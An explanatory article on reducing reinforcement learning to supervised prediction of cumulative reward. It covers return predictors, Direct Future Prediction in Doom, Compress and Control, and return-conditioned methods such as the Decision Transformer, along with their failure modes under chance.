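# Reducing reinforcement learning to supervised prediction of future cumulative reward

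## What does it mean to turn control into predicting reward?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that act, receive numerical rewards and try to collect as much reward as they can over time. In supervised learning, a more settled branch, a program learns from examples of inputs and their correct outputs to predict the output for a new input. An agent can use supervised learning to predict how much reward will follow each available action, and then take the action with the highest prediction. It has a predictor, a record of its past and a rule for picking the maximum. No teacher shows it the right action, and it doesn't simulate its surroundings or plan ahead. Computer scientists call this a reduction of reinforcement learning to supervised learning, though they disagree about how much of the original problem it removes.

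### Actions, rewards and returns

At each step, an agent picks an action from a finite set, and its environment responds with an observation (such as a camera image, a chess position or a line of text) and a reward, which is a single number. The history is all the actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for every history. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines the environment as a map from a history and an action to the probabilities of the next observation and reward.

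Most textbooks use a narrower formulation, the Markov decision process, in which the agent sees a state that contains everything relevant to the future. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning Performance to Classification Performance*, Langford and Zadrozny (2005) define the problem on histories instead of states. Their definition includes Markov decision processes as the special case in which only the latest observation and action matter. A predictor that takes the whole history as input also doesn't need to assume in advance which part of the past is relevant.

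The return at step $t$ is the cumulative reward from that step on. With a fixed horizon $H$ it is a plain sum over $H$ steps,

$$R_{t,H} = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{t+H-1},$$

so a horizon of 1 counts the immediate reward and nothing else. The alternative is to count all future rewards with shrinking weights, $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Kim and Lee do both. They discount, multiply by $1-\gamma$ so that returns stay between 0 and 1 whenever rewards do, and cut the sum off after $H$ steps. What they cut off is at most $\gamma^H$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ this remainder falls below one hundredth after 44 steps, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ after 459. The discount horizon is the number of steps after which the remainder is negligible, for whatever threshold one chooses.

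Langford and Zadrozny, who prefer the plain sum, show that the choice matters little. If the world ends with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step and gives no reward afterwards, a reward $k$ steps away arrives with probability $\gamma^k$, the same weight that discounting gives it. If rewards are bounded, one can stop counting after enough steps with little loss of accuracy. Under either definition, the agent's goal is a policy with the highest possible expected return.

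### Regression and reductions

*Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, by Barto and Dietterich, compares reinforcement learning with the standard account of supervised learning, in which the learner receives pairs $(x_i, y_i)$. The inputs come from a fixed probability distribution, a function that may include noise assigns the outputs, and the learner must predict outputs for new inputs from the same distribution. When the output is a real number, the task is regression, and the usual measure of error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Two properties of this measure matter for control. First, it is averaged over the input distribution, so an error on a common input counts for more than the same error on a rare one. Second, the prediction that minimises it is the mean output for a given input, so a regression on returns estimates the expected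 return, which the agent wants to maximise.

*On Reductions and Representations of Learning Problems in Euclidean Spaces* (2024) uses "reduction" for any case in which someone solves a problem by translating it into one that already has a solution. *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015) more specifically describes a learning reduction as a method that turns complicated training examples into simpler ones, runs an ordinary learning algorithm on those, and turns its predictions back into an answer to the original problem.

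Their standard example is sorting inputs into one of $k$ classes by asking $k$ yes-or-no questions, one per class. This can go wrong even when every subproblem is solved perfectly. Suppose that for some input the true probabilities of three classes are 48, 26 and 26 per cent. The best answer to "is it this class?" is then "no" for all three, so the procedure guesses at random and is wrong two times in three, whereas choosing the most likely class would be wrong only 52 per cent of the time. Beygelzimer and colleagues call a reduction consistent if optimal solutions to the subproblems always yield an optimal solution to the original problem, so this one is inconsistent. A consistent alternative is to estimate the probability of each class by regression and take the argmax, the class with the highest estimate. If the average squared error of the regressors exceeds its lowest attainable value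 by $\epsilon$, the rate of wrong answers exceeds its own lowest attainable value by at most $\sqrt{2k\epsilon}$.

Control by reward prediction also consists of a regression followed by an argmax. It is consistent only if a perfect predictor gives the best possible policy, and that depends on exactly what the predictor predicts.

### The recipe

The recipe starts from a log of past interaction.

1. For every step $t$ in the log that has at least $H$ rewards from $t$ onwards, form one training example. The input is the history before $t$, the action $a_t$ and the horizon $H$. The output is the observed return $R_{t,H}$.
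2. Fit a function $f(h, a, H)$ to these examples by regression. This function is the return-predictor.
3. At a new history $h$, compute $f(h, a, H)$ for every available action and take the action with the highest value. This is the greedy choice.

Nobody has to label the data because the logged rewards supply the outputs, and one stretch of the log provides examples for many horizons. But an action's ten-step return is unknown until ten rewards have come in, so Kim and Lee have to arrange their agent's training sequence around this delay.

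Their agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), is the most general recent version of the recipe. It uses the full history to predict a probability distribution over returns, rounded to a grid, for each action. It then takes the action with the highest mean return, but with a small fixed probability it picks an action at random. Kim and Lee describe AIQI as essentially a form of Monte Carlo control, a family of methods that estimate the value of actions from complete observed returns. The main alternative is bootstrapping, which trains each prediction on the next step's prediction and so doesn't have to wait for the complete return.

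What does the fitted function approximate? The label attached to an action contains the rewards of everything the agent did afterwards. If the agent was following a policy $\pi$, the mean of those labels is the Q-value of $\pi$,

$$Q^\pi(h, a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[R_{t,H} \mid h, a\right],$$

the expected return if the agent takes $a$ now and follows $\pi$ from then on. If several policies contributed to the log, the mean is a blend of their Q-values, in proportion to how often each of them reached that history and took that action. Nothing in the regression refers to the best return that the agent could obtain after $a$. A better learning algorithm or a longer log brings $f$ closer to $Q^\pi$, and $Q^\pi$ may be a poor guide.

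### A two-step example

An agent chooses between two actions, L and R. L gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing later. R gives no immediate reward but leads to a second choice, between a reward of 3 and a reward of 0. The highest possible return is therefore 3, which requires choosing R first. The table shows what a perfect return predictor would predict for each action, depending on its horizon and on how the agent that produced the log behaved after R.

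| Horizon | Later play in the log | Prediction for L | Prediction for R | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | makes no difference | 1 | 0 | L |
| 2 | picks at random | 1 | 1.5 | R |
| 2 | always picks the 0 | 1 | 0 | L |
| 2 | always picks the 3 | 1 | 3 | R |

At horizon 1 the agent is shortsighted, and more data about immediate rewards won't change that. At horizon 2 the prediction for R depends on what the logged agent did next. If it picked the 3 with probability $p$, the prediction is $3p$, and the greedy choice is right whenever $p$ is above one third.

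In the random case, the predicted return for R is 1.5, which is correct for an agent that goes on to play at random. But the agent that uses the predictor compares predictions again at the second choice, 3 against 0, and takes the 3, so its return is twice what was predicted. This is an example of policy improvement, in which acting greedily on the exact Q-values of one policy gives a policy that is better, or at least no worse.

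If the logged agent always picked the 0, the predictor is just as accurate, but the agent using it takes L and collects only 1. Adding more episodes of the same behaviour to the log would not change this. So the recipe is not consistent in the sense of Beygelzimer and colleagues, because a perfect solution to the regression problem can leave the control problem unsolved. The log also never shows the agent taking the 3, so even an agent placed directly at the second choice would have no data about the option it should take. This is a failure of coverage, the extent to which the data include the situations and actions that a good policy would meet. An agent can escape this by occasionally trying neglected actions and refitting the predictor on the results, but doing so lowers reward while it lasts and may take many rounds.

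Alternatively, supervised learning can produce control by predicting actions instead of rewards. In *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) propose finding "good data", meaning experience with high reward, and training a policy to imitate it. The simplest method they mention is to keep only the best-rewarded tenth of the experience. In the example, a quarter of all episodes under random play go R and then 3, so the best tenth contains only those episodes, and a policy that copies them earns the full 3.

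Imitating only the best episodes can fail when rewards are random. Suppose L gives a reward of 6 one time in five and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.2. The best tenth of the episodes now consists entirely of lucky runs of L, so a policy that copies them takes L every time. A return-predictor averages over lucky and unlucky runs, estimates 1.2 for L and 1.5 for R, and still chooses R. Eysenbach and colleagues use less crude filters, and they acknowledge that imitation is the easy part and that the challenge is getting good data.

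### How the two kinds of learning differ

Barto and Dietterich explain the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised learning with the example of a person looking for good mobile phone reception. The person walks around and checks the signal strength. Each reading shows how good the current spot is, but not which direction leads to a better one. A supervised version of the task would provide a list of places and the best spot in each.

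Barto and Dietterich distinguish the search from supervised prediction in two ways. A supervised learner receives its inputs from a fixed distribution, while the person with the phone decides where to stand and therefore which data to collect. The person also wants to find the one best spot, whereas a supervised learner would want an accurate map of the signal everywhere. Barto and Dietterich add that the search must include some bad choices, because an option is better only relative to another, and establishing which is better requires examining both.

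They then ask whether one can convert either problem into the other. One can easily turn a supervised learning problem into a reinforcement learning problem by giving the learner more reward the smaller its prediction error, though doing so is pointless. They contradict the idea behind the recipe when they write of the opposite conversion, "In general, there is no way to do this."

Barto and Dietterich consider fitting a function to observed rewards and maximising it. A perfect fit would work, but they object that accuracy is the wrong target for an imperfect one, because a function can be a terrible approximation and still have its maximum in the right place. In the two-step example, predictions of 40 for L and 41 for R are absurd but lead to the right action. A more worrying problem is that a function can have a low average error and still have its maximum in the wrong place. Suppose that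 99 per cent of the first choices in a log of otherwise random play are L. A predictor that gives L its correct value of 1 but gives R 0.9 instead of 1.5 picks the wrong action, yet this mistake adds only 0.0036 to the average squared error because R is so rare. Barto and Dietterich suggest requiring that the fitted function at least rank the training examples in the right order, but they note that the resulting optimisation problem is no longer equivalent to supervised learning.

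Sequential decisions add another difficulty, because an agent's mistakes affect the situations it faces later. Their example is a program that learns to steer a car by copying a good human driver. It may be right in 99.99 per cent of the situations such a driver meets, but one error can put the right-hand wheels off the road. The good driver never left the road, so the training data contain nothing about how to get back. A return-predictor has the same problem, because its choices can lead to histories that are missing from the log. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a recent survey, still distinguishes reinforcement learning from ordinary supervised learning on the grounds that the agent's actions shape the data it will later see, which supervised learning assumes they do not. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, likewise treat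 predicting the cumulative reward of a given policy and using such predictions to guide exploration as separate parts of reinforcement learning.

Barto and Dietterich object to calling bootstrapping methods supervised because the labels come from the learner's own estimates instead of from outside, and because the distribution of situations shifts as the policy changes. Training on complete observed returns removes the first objection, since each label is a sum of rewards that the agent really received, but the second still applies. Fitting a model to a log that has already been collected can therefore be regression in the full sense, while the cycle of acting, collecting and refitting involves more than regression. On this reading, the verdict that no conversion exists is compatible with a recipe that uses regression. Barto and Dietterich themselves allow that newer formulations can blur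 the distinction or make it irrelevant.

### Knowing what to predict

Langford and Zadrozny work in the opposite direction, asking which prediction problems an agent would have to solve to act optimally. They find one for each of the $T$ steps of the task. At step 1, the problem is to pick the action with the highest expected return, assuming an optimal policy takes over afterwards. At step 2, the problem is the same for the histories that the agent's own choice at step 1 leads to, and so on to the last step. Each is a classification problem in which different wrong answers lose different amounts of reward, which they summarize as "do regression and pick the best".

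Their central result is that the regret of a policy exactly equals the sum of the regrets of its $T$ steps. The regret of a policy is the difference between the best attainable expected return and its own. The regret of a step is the expected return lost by that step's choice if all later choices were optimal. In the example, an agent that takes L loses 2 at step 1 and nothing afterwards, and its return of 1 is 2 below the best. An agent that takes R and then the 0 loses nothing at step 1 and 3 at step 2. The equation holds without assumptions about independence, hidden states or the number of possible situations.

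This reduction is consistent, since solving all $T$ problems perfectly gives an optimal policy. Yet Langford and Zadrozny do not conclude that reinforcement learning is classification. In their view, choosing the right quantities to predict and predicting them accurately still does not solve temporal credit assignment, the problem of working out how past actions affect later reward. For example, a chess player who loses after forty moves cannot tell from the result alone which move was bad. Their analysis assumes that the classifiers succeed, which obscures the questions of how to explore and where to find training examples. They acknowledge this, and add in a footnote that they have connected classification only to the minimum difficulty of reinforcement learning, because they did not fully address how an agent would gain the information it needs to learn these predictions.

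The correct label for R at step 1 is 3, but assigning it requires already knowing that the right move at step 2 is to take the 3. Langford and Zadrozny discuss several possible sources for such labels. A human expert who knows the optimal policy could supply them, though the work grows with the square of the number of steps. A simulator that can produce the consequences of any action in any state would also do, but it takes a lot of computation. Being able to reset the environment to its starting point helps too. *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, an annotated list of similar results, shows how general this pattern is. The entries with a guarantee reduce reinforcement learning to regression or yes-or-no classification, and each assumes some extra help: access to the optimal policy during training, knowledge of which states an optimal policy would visit, a simulator, or a reset.

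Fitting observed returns requires no such help, but its labels credit an action for a later opportunity only to the extent that the agent in the log used it. Langford and Zadrozny would label R with 3, whereas the label would average 1.5 in a log of random play and be 0 in a log of the policy that always takes the 0. The average of 1.5 is enough to favor R here because L yields only 1. If L yielded 2, choosing the action with the higher predicted return would miss the 3, even with a perfect predictor of returns under random play.

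## How have reward predictors been built and used to act?

An agent that misses the reward of 3 because L gives 2 can correct its mistake by acting on its predictions, adding the results to the log and refitting the predictor.

### Monte Carlo control

Monte Carlo control is the simplest form of this cycle. The agent uses regression to fit a return predictor to its logged experience. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small probability $\epsilon$ it picks an action at random. It refits the predictor after each batch of new experience.

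After random play, the predictor values R at 1.5, so the agent prefers L. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, it picks R only by chance, in one episode out of twenty. At the second choice it compares 3 with 0 and takes the 3 in 95 per cent of cases. The new labels for R therefore average 2.85, and a predictor that learns from the new episodes alone ranks R above L. The agent's better play at the second choice raised the labels for R, so it didn't need to be told what an optimal policy would do after R.

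Old data delay the correction. Suppose the log starts with 1,000 episodes of random play, about 500 of which began with R. The average label for R passes 2 only when 37 per cent of the labels for R are new, which takes about 5,900 more episodes. An agent that discards old experience switches much sooner but has fewer examples to learn from.

It is harder to recover from a log in which the agent always picked the 0. Unless the predictor overestimates the reward of the option it has no data on, the agent needs two random picks in a row to find the 3, which happens in one episode out of 400. Random picks also reduce reward once the predictions are right. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the agent then averages about 2.8 instead of 3, so designers usually lower $\epsilon$ over time.

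For decades, most researchers preferred bootstrapping to Monte Carlo methods, although in theory Monte Carlo methods had looked safer when the predictor was an approximate function instead of a table. In *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future*, Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2016) trace this preference to experiments on a few standard examples. They also cite Jordan and Rumelhart's 1992 argument that supervised learning has the advantage when feedback is frequent and has many dimensions, whereas reinforcement learning suits a single, sparse reward. Dosovitskiy and Koltun built their agent for a setting with frequent feedback.

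### Direct Future Prediction

The Direct Future Prediction method learned to play scenarios from Doom, a first-person shooter. At each step the network receives a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels, the agent's current measurements (ammunition, health and number of kills) and a goal vector, which sets how much each measurement matters. For every available action, the network predicts how much each measurement will have changed 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps later. With 256 possible actions, the network makes 4,608 predictions per step.

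These changes are returns under another name. The change in a measurement $m$ over $\tau$ steps is the sum of its changes at each step,

$$m_{t+\tau} - m_t = \sum_{k=1}^{\tau} \left(m_{t+k} - m_{t+k-1}\right),$$

so if the reward is the change in $m$, the network's target is the return with horizon $\tau$. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and observed changes. To act, the agent multiplies the predictions by the goal vector, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total.

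That total includes only the predictions for 8, 16 and 32 steps ahead, weighted 0.5, 0.5 and 1. A kill within the next 8 steps adds to all three predictions, so it has a total weight of 2, compared with 1.5 for a kill in steps 9 to 16 and 1 for a kill in steps 17 to 32. This is a coarse form of discounting. The longest horizon, 32 steps, is 3.66 seconds of play.

The goal vector is also an input to the network, because what happens after an action depends on what the agent is trying to do. An agent that seeks health will have more of it after three seconds than one that attacks. The predictions are therefore Q-values of the policy that pursues the given goal.

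Dosovitskiy and Koltun's network has one branch for the average over all actions and another for the differences between actions. This split addresses Barto and Dietterich's worry that a predictor can be accurate on average and still rank the actions wrongly. A single action lasts about a tenth of a second and has little effect on health three seconds later, so most of the prediction is the same for every action. Without the split, the score in one test fell from 22.6 kills per episode to 16.5.

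The agent begins with random actions and gradually reduces their share. It trains on examples from its most recent 20,000 steps, equivalent to 38 full one-minute episodes, so its labels come from recent versions of its policy.

Dosovitskiy and Koltun tested it in four scenarios. In Basic, the agent steadily loses health and must gather health kits in a square room. Navigation moves the task to a maze and adds poison vials. In Battle, monsters attack the agent in a maze while it gathers ammunition and health, and Battle 2 uses a more complicated maze. They compared it with DQN (a deep Q-network, which learns by bootstrapping), A3C (then widely regarded as the state of the art) and DSR (deep successor reinforcement learning). DSR ran so slowly that they tested it only in Basic, after ten days of training. The other methods trained for 50 million steps.

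| Method | Basic (final health) | Navigation (final health) | Battle (kills) | Battle 2 (kills) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 89.1 | 25.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| A3C | 97.5 | 59.3 | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| DSR | 4.6 | – | – | – |
| Direct Future Prediction | 97.7 | 84.1 | 33.5 | 16.5 |

The margin is widest in the two battle scenarios, where the agent predicts three measurements instead of one. To find out how much the extra measurements contributed, Dosovitskiy and Koltun removed predictions in a version of Battle with varied wall textures. The full model made 22.6 kills per episode. Predicting all measurements at only the longest horizon gave 17.2, predicting only kills at all six horizons gave 10.3, and predicting only kills at the longest horizon gave 5.0. The last variant is the closest to simply predicting one return over one horizon. Much of the method's performance therefore came from the richer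 training signal, as Jordan and Rumelhart's argument would suggest, so the comparison with DQN and A3C does not isolate the effect of using complete returns instead of bootstrapping.

How well the predictor generalized also depended on the variety of its training data. An agent trained in a single Battle maze made 33.6 kills there but only 3.9 in mazes with unfamiliar textures. After training on 90 differently textured mazes, it made 22.6 in ten new ones. In September 2016, a larger model trained on varied mazes won the Full Deathmatch track of the Visual Doom AI Competition, which used environments new to all entrants. Its score was more than 50 per cent above the runner-up's.

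Because the goal is an input, one can change it after training. Dosovitskiy and Koltun compared an agent trained with a single goal to agents trained with a random goal in each episode. The random goals had weights either between 0 and 1 or between −1 and 1.

| Goal in the test (ammunition, health, kills) | Measured outcome | Trained on (0.5, 0.5, 1) | Random goals, 0 to 1 | Random goals, −1 to 1 |
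|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 1) | kills | 33.6 | 31.5 | 28.9 |
| (0, 0, 1) | kills | 11.5 | 20.6 | 24.6 |
| (0, 1, 0) | health | 2.7 | 77.8 | 69.6 |
| (1, 1, −1) | health | −2.0 | 4.4 | 83.6 |

The agent trained on a single goal did badly on new ones, perhaps because its predictions described the consequences of pursuing the old goal. The agents trained on random goals adapted much better and did only slightly worse on the standard goal. Success on the pacifist goal in the last row required training with negative weights.

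Every agent also made fewer kills when kills were the only goal than when health and ammunition counted too. The short horizon probably explains this. An agent that predicts less than four seconds ahead will not value a health kit that would let it fight half a minute later, unless the goal vector gives health its own weight. The people who chose the weights therefore made up for some of the predictor's short horizon.

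Ellefsen and Torresen (2019), in *Self-Adapting Goals Allow Transfer of Predictive Models to New Tasks*, automated that choice. They kept one of the original trained predictors and added a small network that sets the three weights from the current measurements. An evolutionary algorithm improved this network over 5,000 episodes, whereas training the predictor had taken around 95,000. The evolved weights made no significant difference in the original Battle scenario. In a harder version, with tougher monsters, a weak and unarmed player and a penalty for dying, they significantly outperformed both the standard goal and a hand-written rule that stopped the agent from attacking when its health fell below half. Because the predictor was unchanged, the whole gain came from a better choice of what to maximise. The best evolved network favoured collecting ammunition when the agent had little and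 attacking once it had some.

### Compress and Control

Veness, Bellemare and colleagues (2014), in *Compress and Control*, estimate returns with density models instead of regression. They group past screens by the action the agent took and the return that followed, then train a density model on each group to assign a probability to any given screen. To evaluate an action on a new screen, they check which groups the screen resembles, and predict a high return if it resembles screens that came before high returns.

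Bayes' rule makes this exact. Write $\nu(s \mid z, a)$ for the probability of state $s$ among the occasions when the agent took action $a$ and then received return $z$, and $\nu(z \mid a)$ for how often $z$ follows $a$. Then

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{z} z \; \frac{\nu(s \mid z, a)\,\nu(z \mid a)}{\sum_{z'} \nu(s \mid z', a)\,\nu(z' \mid a)}.$$

The fraction is the probability of return $z$ given the state and action, so the sum is the expected return. The agent takes the action with the highest value, except when it occasionally picks one at random.

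The name refers to a correspondence between probability and file compression. A good compressor needs about $-\log_2 p$ bits for data of probability $p$, so any compression program implies a density model, and the training loss is the length of the compressed file. Suppose that in the video game Pong, the player has won the next point after the action "up" as often as they have lost it. If storing the current screen takes 97 extra bits when it is compressed with the screens that preceded wins, and 100 with those that preceded losses, a win is $2^3 = 8$ times as likely as a loss. With a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the predicted return is $8/9 - 1/9$, or about 0.78.

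Veness and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true Q-values of a fixed policy. The proof requires finite numbers of states and actions, an environment in which the policy keeps returning to every situation, and density models that converge to the true distributions. If the models' error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ observations, so does the error in the Q-values. They checked this on a simplified Blackjack with 200 states, where the estimates closely tracked ordinary Monte Carlo averages and were slightly better early on. But the theorem doesn't cover control, because an agent that acts on its estimates keeps changing the policy whose Q-values it is estimating.

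The control experiments used Atari games and a horizon of 80 steps, roughly five seconds. An episode of Pong ends when one player reaches 21 points, so scores run from −21 to 21. After two million steps, agents using a standard compression algorithm (Lempel-Ziv) averaged −0.09 and agents using a simple count-based model averaged 3.29, which means they won about half their games. Agents using a logistic regression model averaged only −17.87. Agents using SkipCTS, a more sophisticated model, played Pong near-optimally and achieved competitive scores in Freeway and Q\*bert.

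Veness and colleagues also used SkipCTS as a simulator, searching through the futures it generated for good moves. The best of these planning agents scored no higher than −14 in Pong and did no better than random play in the other two games, despite using orders of magnitude more computation. Predicting the return directly avoids a problem with simulating many steps, where each step's error feeds into the next. In these games, a model too inaccurate for planning was still good enough for choosing actions without it, though Veness and colleagues thought it premature to draw general conclusions.

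The method needs more computation as the number of possible returns grows. That number is small in Pong, but discounting can make it grow exponentially with the horizon. Veness and colleagues suggested rounding returns to a grid, as Kim and Lee's AIQI does.

### Returns as inputs

In 2019 several groups reversed the prediction, making the return an input and the action the output. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed training a network to output an action given the state, the desired return and the horizon. The training examples come from past behaviour. If an agent took action $a$ in state $s$ and then collected 7 points over 20 steps, $a$ is the correct output for the input "state $s$, 7 points, 20 steps". Any stretch of behaviour can be used this way, whatever return it earned, so a single run of 1,000 steps provides about half a million examples.

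*Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with a small deterministic environment. One action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Another gives a reward of 2, followed by an unavoidable reward of −1. To get a return of 1, the agent should take the first action if the target is one step and the second if it is two.

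Their full algorithm starts from random episodes and keeps only the best ones so far. It trains the network to predict the logged actions using a cross-entropy loss, which penalises the network for giving low probability to the action the agent took. It then requests returns between the best episodes' average return and one standard deviation above it, and adds the resulting episodes to the data. During an episode, the program subtracts each reward from the desired return and each step from the horizon. For example, after the agent collects 3 of 10 requested points, the program requests the remaining 7.

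Over 20 runs per task, upside-down reinforcement learning roughly matched DQN at landing a simulated spacecraft but did worse than another baseline, A2C. It beat both in a Doom scenario, did well on a swimming robot and learned slowly to balance a double pendulum. Its advantage was clearer when Srivastava and colleagues withheld all rewards until the end of the episode. Most of the baselines then became unstable or failed, while upside-down learning kept much of its performance. A trained spacecraft agent also followed requests for lower returns, with a correlation of about 0.98 between desired and obtained returns.

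Srivastava and colleagues quote Barto and Dietterich's conclusion that there is no general way to convert reinforcement learning into supervised learning, and claim to bridge the gap between the two. They change the goal by training their agent to follow commands, and acknowledge that it doesn't formally maximise expected return.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to a fixed log, with no further interaction. Its network is a transformer, the type behind modern language models, and takes the most recent steps as a sequence of desired remaining returns, states and actions. It learns to predict the next action, using cross-entropy loss for discrete actions and squared error for continuous ones. At test time the user sets a target return, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the reward arrives.

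The Decision Transformer paper mainly compares its model with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a bootstrapping method that deliberately underestimates the value of actions it has little data on. On four Atari games, with 1 per cent of a large log as training data, the Decision Transformer scored higher than CQL on Breakout and Seaquest, slightly lower on Pong and much lower on Qbert (15.4 against 104.2). Its lead on Breakout, 267.5 to 211.1, is smaller than the variation between its three runs. On simulated walking robots, it averaged 74.7 to CQL's 63.9.

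In a further test, the agent had to pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the third. After training on 1,000 random episodes, the Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8 per cent of the time and CQL 13.1 per cent. Imitating only the successful episodes achieved 69.9 per cent, so most of the benefit came from knowing how each episode ended. On the robot tasks, imitating the best tenth of the data scored about as well on average as the Decision Transformer. The transformer was clearly better than this method only on Atari, where data were scarce. On Breakout, imitating the best tenth scored 28.5, perhaps because it discarded nine tenths of an already small dataset.

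### Requests for lucky outcomes

Like methods that imitate the best episodes, return-conditioned methods can fail when rewards depend on chance. Suppose an agent can take a safe action that always gives a reward of 5, or a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The training log contains equal numbers of both, and every return of 10 in it came from a gamble. When conditioned on a return of 10, a perfectly trained model will therefore always gamble, and its average return will be 1.

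More data don't help, because the model has learned exactly what its training objective required. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the policy that such training reaches with unlimited data. If $\beta$ is the policy that produced the log, the probability of action $a$ on a request for return $R$ is

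$$\pi(a \mid s, R) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(R \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(R \mid s)}.$$

For the gamble and $R = 10$ this gives $0.5 \times 0.1 / 0.05 = 1$, and for the safe action it gives 0.

The formula contains $P_\beta(R \mid s, a)$, the distribution of returns after each action, which Compress and Control also estimates. An agent could average over this distribution, get 1 for the gamble and 5 for the safe action, and choose correctly. Return conditioning instead uses the distribution to find which action most often preceded the requested outcome. It fails because of this selection rule, since the log contains enough information to make the right decision.

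In this example, requesting 5 would solve the problem, but the user would have to know that 5 is the highest return the agent can reliably get. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a case in which no request works. One action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, another gives it with probability 0.1, and the log contains the better action only 10 per cent of the time. Each action then accounts for half of the episodes with reward 1, because $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.9 \times 0.1$. If asked for 1, the model chooses each action half the time and gets the reward in 50 per cent of episodes, when always choosing the better action would get it in 90 per cent.

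*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a similar trap in Connect Four. The opponent plays perfectly, except that it occasionally fails to block the rightmost column. An agent can guarantee a win by playing carefully to the end, or it can try to win quickly by stacking four pieces in that column. Stacking usually fails, but the past games in which it worked look like good play.

### Conditions for success

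Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return conditioning gets close to the requested return under three conditions:

1. The requested return occurs in the log with probability at least $\alpha$ from every starting state.
2. The environment is nearly deterministic, so that each action leads to its usual reward and next state except with probability at most $\epsilon$ (here a property of the environment, unrelated to random exploration).
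3. The request stays consistent during the episode, falling by exactly the reward received at each step.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and episodes of $H$ steps, the average return then falls short of the request by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

If the environment is deterministic, $\epsilon$ is 0 and so is the shortfall. Requesting the best achievable return then produces an optimal policy, provided the log contains that return. In the gambling example, with payoffs divided by 10 to fit the scale, $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $H = 1$. The bound on the shortfall is 2.2, which guarantees nothing because returns can't exceed 1.

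These results assume unlimited data. With a finite log, rare returns are a problem even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct one with two branches. The better branch gives a reward of 1 per correct step, but the logged agent takes the correct step only 10 per cent of the time. The worse branch gives 0.5 per correct step, and the agent is correct half the time. A return of $k$ requires $k$ correct steps on the better branch, with probability proportional to $0.1^k$, or $2k$ on the worse one, with probability proportional to $0.25^k$. Moderate returns therefore come mostly from the worse branch. Only the better branch can return more than $H/2$, and observing such a return takes on the order of $10^{H/2}$ episodes, or ten billion for $H = 20$.

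Dynamic programming works out the value of each step from the best available next step, so it needs only enough examples of the individual steps. It can also combine parts of different episodes, which researchers call trajectory stitching. Suppose the log contains episodes in which the agent chose R and then the 0, and others that started at the second choice, where the agent took the 3. Dynamic programming passes the value of 3 back to R. Return conditioning would need an example of an episode that began at the first choice and earned 3, and the log has none. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return conditioning can't stitch in general, even with unlimited data. A single round of Monte Carlo regression would also label R with 0. But an agent that keeps acting and refitting would take the 3 whenever it reached the second choice, and the labels for R would rise.

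The Decision Transformer's results are consistent with these conditions. It did especially well on robot logs in which half the data came from an expert, so high returns were common, and on finding shortest paths in a fixed graph, where nothing depends on chance. Brandfonbrener and colleagues concluded that return conditioning alone was unlikely to be a general solution for learning from fixed logs.

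### Repairs

Schmidhuber had anticipated the problem of chance. For random environments, he proposed replacing the observed return in each training example with an estimate of the expected return. In the gambling example, the labels would become 1 and 5, and a request for 5 would select the safe action. But estimating expected returns means predicting rewards, which the method was meant to avoid (the paper's subtitle begins "Don't Predict Rewards"). Schmidhuber also notes that when the next state is random too, the estimates require dynamic programming and the method adopts central parts of traditional reinforcement learning.

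He also suggested commands of the form "more than this much reward". In the gambling example, every safe action and one gamble in ten satisfy a request for more than 4, so the model would choose the safe action about 91 per cent of the time. It would still gamble if asked for more than 6. Srivastava and colleagues left judging which commands are feasible to future work. They suspected that in many environments with limited randomness, an agent can recover from bad luck by reacting to what has happened.

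Later work extended the approach. *RvS* (2021) put methods that condition on returns and methods that condition on a goal state into one framework. *You Can't Count on Luck* traced the failure in environments with chance to conditioning on outcomes that partly reflect luck, and proposed a method named ESPER for these environments. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) describes a 2022 variant by Zheng and colleagues that let the Decision Transformer continue learning by interaction. The variant replaced the fixed choice of action with a random one and rewarded variety, which restored the exploration that had been unnecessary when learning from a fixed log. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a separate desired return for each of several objectives.

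Researchers continued to work on the theoretical weaknesses, as the title of *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) suggests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls trajectory stitching "the central limitation" of the Decision Transformer and covers variants that address it, including QDT and Elastic DT. Kim and Lee's AIQI (2026) goes back to the older order, with the action as input and the return as output. It chooses actions by their mean return, so it would take the safe 5 if its predictions were accurate.

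## When is predicting the reward of a poor policy enough to act well?

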